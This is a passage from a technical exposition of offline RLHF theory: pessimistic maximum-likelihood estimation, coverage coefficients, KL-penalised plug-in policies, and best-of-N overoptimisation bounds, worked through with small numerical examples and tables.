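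For a1 and a2, the coverage term is about √n because only one comparison gives information about the first feature. This cancels the 1/√n factor in the penalty, which stays at about 46.5 however large n becomes. a4 differs from the baseline, a3, only in the second feature, so its coverage term is about 1 and its penalty is about 46.5/√n. a3 has no penalty. The table uses the fitted weights after a wrong label, (1.36, 0.10, −1.46).

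| Response | True reward | Fitted score | Pessimistic score, n = 100 | n = 10,000 | n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | −0.9 | 1.46 | −45.2 | −45.0 | −45.0 |
| a2 | −1.0 | 1.36 | −45.1 | −45.1 | −45.1 |
| a3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a4 | 0.1 | 0.10 | −4.57 | −0.36 | 0.05 |

The formula ignores the length limit, so it gives scores near −45, lower than any permitted weights could produce. With the limit enforced, a1 and a2 could score no lower than about −1.6, which is still well below a3's score.

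The method therefore avoids the two bad responses from the start, whichever way the single comparison goes. But it chooses a3 until the penalty on a4 falls below 0.1, which takes about 216,000 comparisons. Until then it loses 0.1, compared with an average of about 0.27 for the argmax policy.

This threshold depends heavily on constants that the theory does not determine precisely. It grows with the square of C, so C = 2 would raise it to about 860,000. The value of λ that Zhu and colleagues suggest would double the original threshold to about 430,000. It would also reduce the penalty on a1 and a2 to about 2.8, which is still enough to rule them out. The lemma's proof uses a smaller γ than its statement, which would raise the threshold to about 50 million. But the larger γ is valid here because the compared pairs differ by vectors of length 1, which keeps their reward gaps within the range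 where it applies.

These penalties are far larger than the actual uncertainty about a4. The standard error of the fitted θ2 is about 2/√n, so a margin of two standard errors would fall below 0.1 at about 1,600 comparisons. In the simulation by Zhu and colleagues, the pessimistic policy's loss fell towards zero within 500 comparisons. With C = 1 the loss would have stayed at exactly 0.1, so they presumably used a much narrower set.

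### A different baseline reverses the result

As a rule of thumb, Zhu and colleagues recommend setting v to the most common feature vector in the data. In the four-response example, this is the vector of a2, which appears in every comparison. Subtracting the same vector from every response's feature vector changes the penalties but not the argmax policy.

With this baseline, a2 scores 0 and has no penalty. The response a1 differs from a2 only in the well-covered second feature, while a3 and a4 differ in the first feature and so receive penalties that never shrink. By our arithmetic, the method chooses a2 until there are about 216,000 comparisons and a1 after that. It loses 1.1 with a2 and 1.0 with a1, even when the single comparison comes out correctly, which is much worse than the argmax policy.

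Theorem 3.2 still holds, but its bound no longer shrinks with n, because the data contain almost no information about how a4 compares with a2. Zhu and colleagues note that the theorem also holds with any other policy in place of the best one on both sides of the bound. If we choose a policy whose average features equal v, its coverage term is zero, so the learned policy is at least as good as this baseline with probability at least 1 − δ. The guarantee is strong if the baseline is good. With a3 as the baseline, the method does at least as well as a3, but the guarantee is trivial if the baseline is a2, the worst response available.

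Whether "the data cover the best policy" therefore depends on the baseline. In this example the comparisons form two well-understood pairs, a1 with a2 and a3 with a4, joined by one noisy label. A pessimistic method stays in whichever pair contains its baseline.

### How close the method is to the best possible

Theorem 3.10 limits how much better any other algorithm can do with the same data. It considers all problems in which the coverage term of the best policy, with v = 0, is at most Λ. For d > 6, Λ ≥ 2 and sufficiently large n, there are features for which every method has a loss of at least a constant times Λ · √(d/n) on some problem in this class.

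The proof uses about d/3 prompts with three responses each. At each prompt, labellers often compare a2 with a3, but only a fraction 2/Λ² of the comparisons are between a1 and a3. Response a1 is either slightly better or slightly worse than a2, by a margin too small to detect from so few comparisons. With Λ = 10, for instance, a prompt with 10,000 comparisons has only 200 that involve a1. The estimate of the reward gap between a1 and a3 then has a standard error of about 0.14, so no method can reliably detect a much smaller difference. Whether a1 is better or worse than a2 is independent across prompts, so any method will choose wrongly at many of them.

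The upper bound for pessimistic MLE shrinks at the same rate, so Zhu and colleagues call the method *minimax optimal* up to constant factors. This means that no method can have a much smaller worst-case loss over this class of problems. Other methods may still do better on particular problems, and the "constant" includes 1/γ, which is already 19 in the four-response example.

### The advantage depends on how we judge a method

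The class in Theorem 3.10 contains only problems whose best policy is well covered. *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* removes this restriction for plain bandits with direct rewards. It studies rules that score option i by

average reward of i + α / √n_i,

where n_i is the number of times the data include option i, and then choose the highest score. A negative α gives a pessimistic rule, a positive α an optimistic one, and α = 0 the greedy rule that picks the highest average.

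As noted earlier, rules with a suitable bonus or penalty share the same worst-case rate when only the counts are fixed, and so does the greedy rule. More detailed bounds separate them. Let Δ_i be how much worse option i is than the best. Leaving out logarithms and small terms, the paper bounds the loss of each rule as follows, where we may choose whichever option i gives the smallest bound:

| Rule | Bound on the loss, up to constants |
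|---|---|
| Pessimistic | Δ_i + 1/√n_i |
| Optimistic | Δ_i + the largest 1/√n_j among options j worse than i |
| Greedy | Δ_i + 1/√n_i + the largest 1/√n_j among options j worse than i |

The pessimistic rule needs plenty of data on one good option. The optimistic rule needs plenty of data on every option worse than some good one, because otherwise it will pick a bad option that the data have not ruled out. The bound for the greedy rule requires both.

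This is consistent with Theorem 3.9, which compares the methods on a problem where the data cover the best policy. Without that coverage, pessimism can fail badly. In the mirror image of the four-response problem, where a1 is best, pessimistic MLE with a3 as its baseline loses 1.1 until about 216,000 comparisons and 1.0 afterwards.

The paper proves that, even with only two options, no rule does nearly as well on every problem as the best rule for that problem. Whichever option is better, a rule that slightly favours it makes far fewer mistakes. No single rule can match the better-suited rule in both cases, and the ratio of its loss to that rule's loss can grow without limit as the data increase.

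Justifying pessimism therefore requires another criterion. The paper divides the loss on each problem by the difficulty of estimating the best option's value when we already know which option is best. On this scale, missing a good option counts more when the data contain more trials of it. The LCB rule is optimal by this measure up to a logarithmic factor, while the greedy and optimistic rules can do worse than it by an arbitrarily large factor.

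This measure makes sense for a developer who wants to avoid mistakes that the available data could have prevented. However, users lose the same amount of reward from a missed response whether or not the data could have revealed it.

The paper also explains why problems that favour pessimism may be more common. Suppose m of k options, chosen at random, have unlimited data and each of the others has one trial. The pessimistic rule then has a smaller upper bound than the optimistic rule with probability at least 1 − m!(k − m)!/k!. This is only one half for two options, but 99.6% for ten options, five of them with plenty of data. Optimism is favoured only if the plentiful data cover all the bad options and none of the good ones, which rarely happens by chance. In the paper's simulations with many options, pessimism did best on most of the randomly generated problems. Human preference data are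 not random in this way, but if the reference policy is already competent, its common responses will probably include some good ones.

In that case, a simpler rule may be better than pessimism. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* considers direct rewards when the best option makes up more than half the data. Picking the most common option then has an error that shrinks exponentially with the number of trials N, while the LCB rule's error bound shrinks only like 1/√N. If the best option supplies 80% of the data, the paper's formula gives an error of about 2 in 10 billion at N = 100. The paper also proves that the LCB rule cannot attain the best rate both here and when the best option is less common without advance knowledge of which case applies. In the four-response example, however, the simpler rule would choose a2, which is the most common response but also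 the worst.

### Beyond linear rewards

Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, extend the method to general classes of reward functions, which may include neural networks. They keep every reward function whose log-likelihood is within a fixed amount ζ of the maximum, instead of drawing an ellipsoid around the fitted weights. They score each policy by the lowest value, over this set, of its expected reward minus that of a reference distribution, which plays the role of v.

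In the four-response example, after a wrong label, the true weights have a log-likelihood only about 1.1 below the maximum from that label, so this set includes them for any reasonable ζ. With ζ = 3, a conventional choice for two free parameters, about 2,400 comparisons would be enough to establish that a4 beats a3. This is our own arithmetic, but it suggests that the requirement of 216,000 came mostly from the shape and size of the ellipsoid.

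The coverage coefficient of Zhan and colleagues is a worst-case ratio. For each reward function r in the class, they divide the error that r makes about the target policy's advantage over the reference by the typical error that r makes on the compared pairs. If the largest such ratio is small, then no reward function can fit the comparisons well and still badly misjudge the target policy. With probability at least 1 − δ, the loss is at most a constant times

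(coverage coefficient) · κ · √(log(𝒩/δ) / n),

where κ plays the role of 1/γ and 𝒩 measures how many substantially different preference models the class contains. For linear rewards this recovers Theorem 3.2 up to logarithmic factors. The result assumes that rewards are bounded and that the class contains the true reward function.

A richer class of reward functions makes coverage harder. If the class contains every function, the coefficient can reach the square root of the largest ratio between a whole response's probability under the target policy and its probability in the data. This ratio is the product of the ratios for each token. If a policy is 1.1 times as likely as the data distribution to produce each of 100 tokens, it is about 14,000 times as likely to produce the whole response, and the bound requires about 14,000 times as many comparisons.

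Zhan and colleagues prove that good coverage of each separate step cannot replace coverage of whole responses. Labellers judge only whole responses, so even when the true reward is a sum of per-step rewards, there are problems on which every method has a loss that does not shrink with n. Pessimism cannot remove this loss, because it comes from a limit of the data.

### Why nobody can compute the exact method for a neural network

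With four responses, one line of arithmetic gives the minimum over the confidence set, but with a neural reward model, finding it requires training a new network. That network must give the current policy the lowest possible score while still fitting the comparisons almost as well as the best-fitting model. The worst-case network depends on the policy, so the search for it has to be repeated whenever the policy changes. If the search misses the true minimum, the policy's score is too high and the proof no longer applies.

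Zhan and colleagues call this step computationally hard in general. They suggest a feasible version of the method that replaces the strict limit on log-likelihood with a penalty in the training objective. Huang and colleagues say that measuring reward uncertainty efficiently is perhaps the greatest barrier to pessimism in language models. They note that earlier provable methods either made restrictive assumptions about the policies or had no implementation faithful to the theory.

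The ellipsoid is hard to use in practice. A reward model with 6 billion parameters, the size used for InstructGPT, would need a matrix with 3.6 × 10¹⁹ entries. The non-linear version of Lemma 3.1 also contains an error term that does not shrink as n grows, so a penalty based on the lemma would remain even for responses with unlimited data.

Freezing the network and treating only its last layer as uncertain makes the matrix manageable. With 4,096 features, it has about 17 million entries. But this ignores uncertainty about the features themselves, and the penalty still does not fit easily into PPO, which needs a separate score for each response. Zhu and colleagues apply their penalty to the policy's average feature vector. If a policy adds a poorly understood feature to its answer on one prompt and removes it on another, equally common prompt, the two changes cancel and the policy receives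 no penalty for them. Penalizing each response separately is also safe, because the average of the separate penalties is never smaller than the penalty on the average, but it would penalize both changes.

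## Whether the KL penalty makes pessimism unnecessary

Nobody can compute exact pessimism for a neural reward model, but the standard objective already includes a KL penalty for moving away from the reference policy. Zhu and colleagues suggest in a remark, without proving a theorem, that this penalty can have a similar effect, because a policy that stays close to the reference policy also stays within the data. They therefore see their analysis as a theoretical reason for the penalty in InstructGPT.

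The KL penalty depends on β and the reference probabilities but, unlike the penalty in pessimistic MLE, not on the number of comparisons. If the reference policy in the four-response example gives each response equally often, the KL penalty is the same for always giving a1 as for always giving a4. Pessimistic MLE with a3 as its baseline penalises a1 far more heavily than a4.

Wu and colleagues prove that the KL-penalised plug-in policy needs no pessimism. Huang and colleagues construct a problem on which the same kind of policy does badly but a method with a stronger penalty does well. The two results are compatible, but explaining why requires the details of both proofs.

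### How far the penalty lets the policy move

The argument of Wu and colleagues starts from the limit on probability ratios mentioned earlier (Lemma 1), which follows from the closed form of the KL-penalised policy. With η = 1/β and all fitted rewards between 0 and 1, that policy satisfies

π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) = exp(η · r̂(x, y)) / Z(x).

The numerator lies between 1 and exp(η). Z(x) is the numerator's average under the reference policy, so it lies in the same range. The ratio is therefore between exp(−η) and exp(η), whatever errors r̂ contains.

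Data that cover the reference policy therefore also cover every policy the plug-in method could output, up to a factor of exp(η). All-policy coverage is normally a demanding condition, but here it follows from coverage of the reference policy.

Wu and colleagues call their condition single-policy coverage, meaning coverage of the reference policy, whereas the guarantee for pessimistic MLE needs coverage of the best policy. Their coefficient is the largest ratio, over all prompts and pairs of responses, of a pair's probability under the reference policy to its probability in the data. It equals 1 if both responses in every pair came from the reference policy. If the reference policy gives some response 10% of the time but the data contain it only 0.1% of the time in each position of the pair, the coefficient is at least 100² = 10,000.

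Their definition uses the frequencies observed in the dataset, which would make the coefficient infinite whenever a possible response is missing from the dataset. Their proof uses the probabilities with which the data were sampled, as we do here.

### Why small reward errors cost little

Let π*_β be the best policy on the KL-penalised measure. Rearranging its closed form expresses the true reward in terms of π*_β, and substituting that into the objective gives

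penalised value of π = β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*_β).

The loss on this measure is therefore β · KL(π ‖ π*_β), an identity Kang also uses. When two policies differ only slightly, their KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the difference.

Suppose two responses are equally good, the reference policy gives each half the time, and β = 1. If the fitted reward wrongly favours one of them by 0.2, the policy gives it 55% of the time and the loss is 0.005. If the error is 0.1, the share is 52.5% and the loss is 0.00125, so halving the error divides the loss by four. An argmax policy doesn't get this benefit, because whenever the error exceeds the true gap between two responses, it can pick the worse one and lose the whole gap.

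Lemma 2 of Wu and colleagues makes this general. The penalised loss is at most

η · E[(r̂(x, a) − r*(x, a))²],

where r* is the true reward and a comes from the KL-penalised policy for some blend of r̂ and r*. The lemma largely follows one in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (Zhao and colleagues, 2024), whose techniques led to the fast rates in this area. According to Wu and colleagues, later work built on it used optimism in the online setting and pessimism in the offline setting. Their own contribution is to reach the same rates with the plain estimate, and to extend them to preferences that no reward function can represent.

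### The offline guarantee

In the proof for the Bradley–Terry model (Theorem 4), Wu and colleagues first subtract from r̂ its average error under the reference policy. They can do this because comparisons determine only differences in reward, and the subtraction does not change the policy. Lemma 2 bounds the loss by η times the mean squared error in the reward gap between a response from the blended policy and a response from the reference policy. They use Lemma 1 to replace the blended policy with the reference policy, which multiplies the bound by an exponential factor, and the coverage coefficient C to replace the reference policy with the data. On the data, the mean squared error of a maximum-likelihood fit is at most of order 1/m, where m is the number of comparisons.

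With probability at least 1 − δ, the penalised loss is therefore at most ε if

m ≥ 6η · exp(2η + 1) · C · log(N/δ) / ε,

where N is the number of candidate reward functions. The true reward must be among them. For a fixed β, a loss ten times smaller requires ten times as many comparisons. The guarantee for pessimistic MLE requires a hundred times as many, but it bounds the loss in true reward without the KL term.

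The factor exp(2η) may be larger than necessary. Only one response in each pair comes from the blended policy, so by our reading exp(η) is enough. The table shows our own calculations with both factors for ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05, C = 1 and 1,000 candidate reward functions.

| β | exp(1/β) | Comparisons required by Theorem 4 | With a single factor of exp(1/β) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 120,000 | 44,000 |
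| 0.5 | 7.4 | 1.8 million | 240,000 |
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 7.8 × 10¹³ | 3.6 × 10⁹ |
| 0.05 | 4.9 × 10⁸ | 7.6 × 10²² | 1.6 × 10¹⁴ |

The guarantee is meaningful at β = 1 or 0.5, but at β = 0.05 even the improved version requires more comparisons than anyone could collect.

The result for general preferences (Theorem 3) treats training as a game between two policies. Each is rewarded for producing the response a labeller would prefer and is subject to a KL penalty. The loss measures how much an ideal opponent could gain against the learned policy compared with the equilibrium. An error here changes both the learned policy and the opponent's best reply, and accounting for both changes produces a factor of exp(8η). Even at β = 1, this theorem requires about 800 times as many comparisons as the Bradley–Terry version with the same number of candidate models.

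Huang and colleagues prove that with general preferences no method can achieve a guarantee based on single-policy coverage. This is consistent with Theorem 3 because they mean coverage of the policy they compare against, and their loss does not include the KL penalty.

### The online guarantee and the simulations

In the online version, each round draws one response from the current plug-in policy and one from the reference policy, asks for a label, refits the reward to all the data so far and updates the policy. Theorem 2 bounds the *regret*, the sum of the penalised losses over T rounds, by a constant times

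exp(η) · d · log(NT/δ).

The proof of the theorem has exp(2η) where the statement has exp(η). Here d is the Eluder dimension, which measures how far new comparisons can still differ from predictions based on earlier ones.

Wu and colleagues describe this as regret of order log T. By our reading, d can grow like log T even if the same pair appears in every round, so the bound as written is closer to (log T)². That is still much better than √T, the usual rate without a KL penalty. Ignoring constants, at a million rounds √T is 1,000 and (log T)² is about 190.

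Wu and colleagues tested the online method on small artificial problems with six possible responses, using random vectors of length five to represent prompts and responses, and ran each setting five times. With β = 1, the plug-in method's regret grew at nearly the same rate as that of optimistic methods, which add a bonus for uncertainty, but ended slightly higher. Wu and colleagues attribute the gap to the larger constant in their bound. The plug-in method also converged with β = 1/2 and β = 1/3.

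These experiments support the online theorem where the exponential factor is small: at β = 1/3, exp(1/β) is only about 20. They used neither a fixed dataset nor a pessimistic method, so they do not test the offline claim. Wu and colleagues call for larger experiments.

### A faster rate for finding the top response

Kang argues that the KL-penalised loss understates how quickly plug-in methods learn. That loss reaches zero only when the whole response distribution is correct, but a developer who uses the reward model to select outputs may only need it to rank the best response first. Kang therefore measures *temperature-zero regret*, the true reward of the best response minus the true reward of the response with the highest fitted reward. Zhu and colleagues use the same loss for the argmax policy.

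If the comparisons come from the reference policy, Kang proves that the expected loss after n comparisons is of order exp(−cn) for some constant c, so about log(1/ε) comparisons are enough for an expected loss of ε. In the online setting, the total loss over all rounds stays bounded however long training continues.

The key condition is a uniform reward gap, meaning that under every candidate reward function, the best response beats every other response the reference policy can give by at least some fixed amount. Small errors in the fit then cannot change the top response, so the loss is either zero or above a fixed threshold. Kang shows that any reward function with a loss above the threshold also has a higher expected log loss on preferences than the true one, by a fixed margin. The probability that such a reward function still fits n comparisons at least as well as the true one falls exponentially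 with n.

Kang's theorem does not contradict Theorem 3.9 of Zhu and colleagues, because Kang keeps the sampling distribution fixed as n grows. In the four-response example, if a fixed share of comparisons is between a2 and a3, the chance of a wrong majority on that pair falls exponentially with n. Reducing it tenfold takes roughly 19 further comparisons of the pair, which requires about 1,900 further comparisons overall if the pair makes up 1% of the data, and 19 million if it makes up one in a million. Poor coverage still matters in Kang's result because it makes c small.

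The gap condition also excludes most reward models in use. If two reward functions prefer different responses and we gradually change one into the other, the top two responses must tie at some point, which the condition forbids. By this reasoning, a class such as "all networks of this shape with bounded weights" can satisfy the condition only if all its networks agree on the top response. The theorem does apply to a finite list of clearly different reward functions.

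### A problem on which the KL penalty fails

Huang and colleagues say that plug-in methods such as PPO and DPO need all-policy coverage, citing Zhu and colleagues and *The Importance of Online Data* (Song and colleagues, 2024). Theorem 3.9 has no KL penalty, but Huang and colleagues also give their own construction that has one.

The simpler version has one prompt, four responses and n comparisons. The reference policy chooses a0 with probability 1/2, a1 and a2 with probability 1/(2n) each, and a3 the rest of the time. The two candidate reward functions, r1 and r2, both assign 1/2 to a0 and 0 to a3. The true reward function, r1, assigns 1 to a1 and 0 to a2, while r2 assigns 0 to a1 and 1 to a2.

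All responses in the data come from the reference policy. The chance that none of the 2n responses is a1 or a2 is (1 − 1/n)^(2n), which is about 13.5% for large n. In that case the two reward functions fit the data equally well, so maximum likelihood may return r2, and Huang and colleagues assume that it does. If a coin toss broke the tie instead, the failure would be half as likely.

Nobody could learn from such data that a1 is best, but the data do show that a0 is a good response, and always giving a0 has a coverage coefficient of only 2. Under the two reward functions, a1 and a2 could each be worth 0, while a0 is worth 1/2 either way, so a pessimist would choose a0 as the safe response.

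We calculated what the plug-in policy does after choosing r2, with n = 10,000. "Shortfall" is the true reward of always giving a0 minus the policy's true reward, and "penalised loss" is Wu and colleagues' measure.

| β | Probability of a0 | Probability of a2 | True reward | Shortfall against a0 | Penalised loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 0.01% | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.00006 |
| 0.2 | 92% | 0.1% | 0.46 | 0.04 | 0.001 |
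| 0.1 | 98% | 1.5% | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.015 |
| 0.05 | 31% | 69% | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.69 |
| 0.04 | 4% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.96 |

A small change in β turns a good policy into a bad one. Huang and colleagues prove that for every β up to 1/(2 log n), which is 0.054 here, the shortfall stays above a constant no matter how large n is. At β = 0.05, both responses that appear in the data become less likely than under the reference policy, and the policy mostly gives a response that no labeller saw. Huang and colleagues connect this to reports that DPO can lower the probabilities of both preferred and rejected responses.

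The row for β = 0.05 also shows why Huang and colleagues consider the KL penalty too weak. By our arithmetic, the policy's coverage coefficient is about 9,500, so the data contain very little information about its responses. Yet its KL divergence from the reference policy is only 6.4, which makes the penalty 0.05 × 6.4 = 0.32. The KL divergence is much smaller than the coverage coefficient because it averages the logarithm of the probability ratio rather than the ratio itself. Huang and colleagues therefore propose adding a χ² term, which penalizes the ratio directly.

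In the simple version, a suitable β can still avoid the failure. β = 0.1 works well in the table, and more generally, we find that setting β = 1/log n reduces the shortfall to about 1/√n. The full construction (Proposition A.1) removes this option by adding a second prompt, where a0 earns only ζ = log 2/(2 log n) and every other response earns 0. This advantage is so small that the policy strongly favours a0 only if β is small. At n = 10,000, ζ is 0.038, and the plug-in policy with β = 0.1 gives a0 59% of the time on this prompt.

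No β suits both prompts. If β is at most 1/(2 log n), the average shortfall is at least 1/16, and if β is larger, the shortfall is at least log 2/(16 log n). The second bound is only 0.005 at n = 10,000, so the theorem allows for a small loss when β is well chosen. But the shortfall can shrink only very slowly, because halving this bound requires squaring the number of comparisons. The χ² method's shortfall on the same problem is at most of order 1/√n.

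As in the example of Zhu and colleagues, a1 and a2 become rarer under the reference policy as the dataset size n grows. If the reference policy were fixed, a developer would eventually see both responses. The construction also relies on having only two candidate reward functions, which forces the fit to give one of the two unseen responses the highest reward. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the drop in probability for the observed responses depends on such a restricted class.

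Proposition A.1 also covers DPO+SFT, a method intended to be pessimistic. It adds a term to the DPO loss that rewards the policy for keeping reference responses likely. Its derivation starts with a policy that does best against the worst plausible reward function, then swaps the order, choosing one reward function first and optimising the policy against it. The swap is valid if any mixture of candidate reward functions is also a candidate. Here the class contains only r1 and r2, not their mixtures, and the extra term has the same value for both, so the swapped method cannot break the tie and fails just as plain DPO does.

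### Why both results hold

Huang and colleagues derive nearly the same limit on probability ratios as Wu and colleagues but draw the opposite conclusion. Wu and colleagues hold β fixed, so exp(1/β) is a constant that does not affect how the bound depends on ε. Huang and colleagues want the policy to approach the best well-covered policy in true reward, which they say requires β to shrink like a power of 1/n. If β = 1/√n and n = 10,000, exp(1/β) is exp(100), or about 3 × 10⁴³.

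Whether β can stay fixed depends on how loss is measured. In the table, at β = 1, the penalised loss is 0.00006, but the policy's reward is 0.19 lower than a0's. The penalised loss is small because the policy is almost exactly the best compromise between reward and closeness to the reference policy, but that compromise still gives the worthless a3 about 38% of the time.

A penalised guarantee does imply one for true reward. For any comparison policy π,

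shortfall against π ≤ penalised loss + β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The policy that always gives a0 has a KL divergence of log 2 ≈ 0.69 from the reference policy. To keep the last term at most ε, we need β ≤ ε/log 2, which makes exp(1/β) at least 2^(1/ε). This is 1,024 for ε = 0.1 but about 10³⁰ for ε = 0.01. The bound of Wu and colleagues therefore gives a useful guarantee on true reward only when ε is fairly large, even though the reference policy covers a0 well, giving it with probability 1/2.

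Wu and colleagues leave open whether the exponential factor is necessary. Our own unpublished calculation, using a variant of the simple construction, suggests that the plug-in method cannot avoid one factor of exp(1/β) in the worst case. The variant changes only the reward of a0, which becomes 0 under both functions. When neither a1 nor a2 appears in the data and the fit picks the wrong function, the plug-in policy has a penalised loss of about exp(1/β)/(2n), as long as this is well below 1.

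In this variant, pessimism reduces the loss on the penalised measure by a factor of 1/β, but the loss still grows exponentially in 1/β. A pessimistic policy that ignores both unseen responses and stays at the reference loses about β · exp(1/β)/(2n). With β = 0.1 and n = 1,000,000, the plug-in policy loses 0.011 and the pessimistic one 0.0011. No method can do much better than the pessimistic policy under both reward functions, because the data do not distinguish them.

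Lemma 1 ties the policy to the reference policy, so it helps only if labellers have compared the reference policy's responses. Labellers have done so in Huang and colleagues' construction, where the failure comes from β. In Zhu and colleagues' example, RLHF can fail at any β because the data need not include the reference policy's responses.

### The four responses with a KL penalty

We can now add a KL penalty to that example. Let the reference policy give each of the four responses a quarter of the time, while the data remain n − 1 comparisons of a1 with a2 and one of a2 with a3. With this reference policy, the plug-in policy includes each feature independently, with probability σ(fitted weight/β). Its mean true reward is therefore

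−σ(θ̂1/β) + 0.1 · σ(θ̂2/β).

The fitted weights for large n are the same as before: θ̂2 is about 0.1, and θ̂1 is 1.36 after a wrong label (probability 27%) and −1.46 after a right one. We calculated all the values below ourselves.

| Policy | True reward after wrong label | True reward after right label | Average true reward | Average penalised loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −0.45 | −0.45 | −0.45 | – |
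| β = 10 | −0.48 | −0.41 | −0.43 | 0.02 |
| β = 1 | −0.74 | −0.14 | −0.30 | 0.18 |
| β = 0.1 | −0.93 | 0.07 | −0.20 | 0.27 |
| Argmax policy | −0.90 | 0.10 | −0.17 | – |

When the label is wrong, each of these plug-in policies is worse than the reference policy. A larger β reduces this shortfall, but only by keeping the policy close to the reference, whose responses include an invented citation half the time.

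Averaged over both outcomes, the KL penalty gives a lower true reward than no penalty. The single label is right 73% of the time, and a strong penalty prevents the policy from making full use of it. Pessimistic MLE with a3 as its baseline earns at least 0 with either label. By penalised loss, β = 10 is the best of the three values and β = 0.1 the worst, which is the reverse of their order by true reward.

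None of this contradicts Wu and colleagues' result, because their coverage coefficient is infinite when the data never include a4, which the reference policy gives a quarter of the time. If the pairs came from the reference policy instead, a dataset of 100 comparisons would contain about 50 in which the two responses differ in the first feature. Those comparisons would show whether people mind an invented citation, so a wrong sign for θ̂1 would be very unlikely.

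We could also keep the data and change the reference policy to match them. Suppose it gives a1 and a2 about half the time each, a3 about once in n responses, and a4 never. The data now cover the reference policy reasonably well, and for a fixed β the penalised loss tends to zero as n grows. With β = 1, however, both the plug-in policy and the best penalised policy approach a true reward of −0.95, because neither can move much probability to a3 or any to a4. Almost every answer from the plug-in policy then contains an invented citation, even though the policy meets its guarantee.

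## Proofs about picking the best of N samples

A developer can optimise against a reward model without training the policy. *Best-of-N* sampling draws N responses from the reference policy, scores them with the reward model and returns the one with the highest score. This is also plug-in optimisation, and a larger N makes it stronger. Because there is no training, we can calculate exactly how best-of-N sampling changes the probability of each response.

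### How far best-of-N moves from the reference policy

Let u be the share of the reference policy's responses that score lower than a given response. For a single draw, u is uniform between 0 and 1 if there are no ties. For the best of N draws, u has density N·u^(N−1), which is also the ratio of the response's new probability to its old one. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio. The average of log u is −1/N for the best of N draws, so

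KL = log N + (N − 1) · (−1/N) = log N − (N − 1)/N.

This gives 0.64 at N = 4, 3.17 at N = 64 and 5.91 at N = 1,000. The formula is only an upper bound when responses can tie or when individual responses have a sizeable probability. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (Beirami et al., 2024) gives an example with two equally likely responses, where the true divergence never exceeds log 2 ≈ 0.69 while the formula grows without limit.

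*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) also bounds other divergences, and one of these bounds implies that the coverage coefficient is at most N²/(2N − 1), which is 2.3, 32 and 500 for the same three values of N. Between N = 4 and N = 1,000, the KL divergence grows about ninefold and the coverage coefficient more than two-hundredfold. So here too, coverage can be very poor even when the KL divergence is modest.

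### A rare response with a wrongly high score

Suppose the reference policy gives A 60% of the time, B 39.5% and C 0.5%. Their fitted rewards are 0, 0.5 and 1, which are correct for A and B, but C's true reward is 0. Best-of-N returns C whenever it draws C at least once, which happens with probability 1 − 0.995^N.

| N | Chance of returning C | Mean fitted reward | Mean true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
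| 1 | 0.5% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 2% | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| 9 | 4% | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| 64 | 27% | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| 1,000 | 99% | 1.00 | 0.00 |

At first, more draws help because they make B more likely to appear. The true reward peaks at N = 9, then falls as C becomes likely to appear, while the fitted reward keeps rising. At N = 1,000, the true reward is lower than with a single draw.

### What a small average error allows

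*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) studies this trade-off for a fixed prompt. It applies the argument of *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, also by Huang and colleagues, to sampling. It takes the reward model as given and assumes only that the model's mean squared error on the reference policy's responses is at most ε². In the example above, ε² is 0.005 × 1² = 0.005. The paper measures performance by the true reward, without subtracting a KL term.

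The error condition is a substantial assumption. In the four-response example of Zhu and colleagues, if the reference policy gives each response a quarter of the time, the mean squared error after a wrong label is about 2.8 regardless of the number of comparisons. The results below therefore give no useful guarantee in that case.

Let C be the coverage coefficient of the policy we compare against. Huang, Block and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a shortfall below ¼ · √(C · ε²), even with unlimited samples, for any C from 16 up to the largest value the reference policy allows. For best-of-N they prove an upper bound which, leaving out constants and logarithms and taking rewards between 0 and 1, is

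C/N + √(N · ε²).

The first term is the loss from drawing too few responses. A comparison policy with coefficient C can give some responses far more often than the reference policy does, and N draws may miss them. The second term is the loss from overoptimisation. Best-of-N multiplies a response's probability by at most N, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality its average reward error is at most √(N · ε²).

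This second term can't be improved in general. If the reward model's only error is to overrate each response in a set of total probability 1/N by ε√N, its mean squared error is ε². Best-of-N draws at least one of these responses about 63% of the time. Huang, Block and colleagues use the same idea to prove a lower bound of order √(N · ε²) on problems where the comparison policy is well covered.

Balancing the two terms gives an N of order (C/ε)^(2/3) and a shortfall of order (C · ε²)^(1/3), which is worse than the ideal √(C · ε²). Reducing the shortfall tenfold requires a thousandfold reduction in mean squared error, compared with a hundredfold reduction for an ideal method.

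A lower bound matches this slower rate. For every N, there is a problem on which best-of-N loses at least about ε^(2/3). The problem may depend on N, so the theorem shows that no single N chosen from ε and C alone does better than this rate on every problem. As stated, it doesn't rule out that a developer who could measure true quality on each problem could find a good N for that problem.

### When a well-chosen N is enough

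Best-of-N reaches the ideal rate under a stronger coverage condition. Let C_∞ be the largest ratio of a response's probability under the comparison policy to its probability under the reference policy. C is the average of this ratio. The first term of the bound becomes exp(−N/C_∞), so N need only be about C_∞ · log(1/ε). The shortfall is then about √(C_∞ · ε²), up to a logarithmic factor.

C and C_∞ are equal if the comparison policy always gives the same response, or if it gives every correct answer in proportion to its reference probability. C_∞ can also be much larger than C. For example, if the comparison policy gives some response 0.1% of the time and the reference policy gives it one time in a million, C_∞ is at least 1,000, but this response adds only 1 to C.

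### Pessimism at sampling time

Huang, Block and colleagues propose an algorithm called InferenceTimePessimism for the cases where these coefficients differ. It aims to sample from the policy that maximises

E[r̂(x, y)] − β · (C_π − 1)/2,

where C_π is the policy's own coverage coefficient. The subtracted term is the χ² penalty discussed earlier. The best policy multiplies each response's reference probability by

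w(y) = max(0, (r̂(x, y) − λ)/β),

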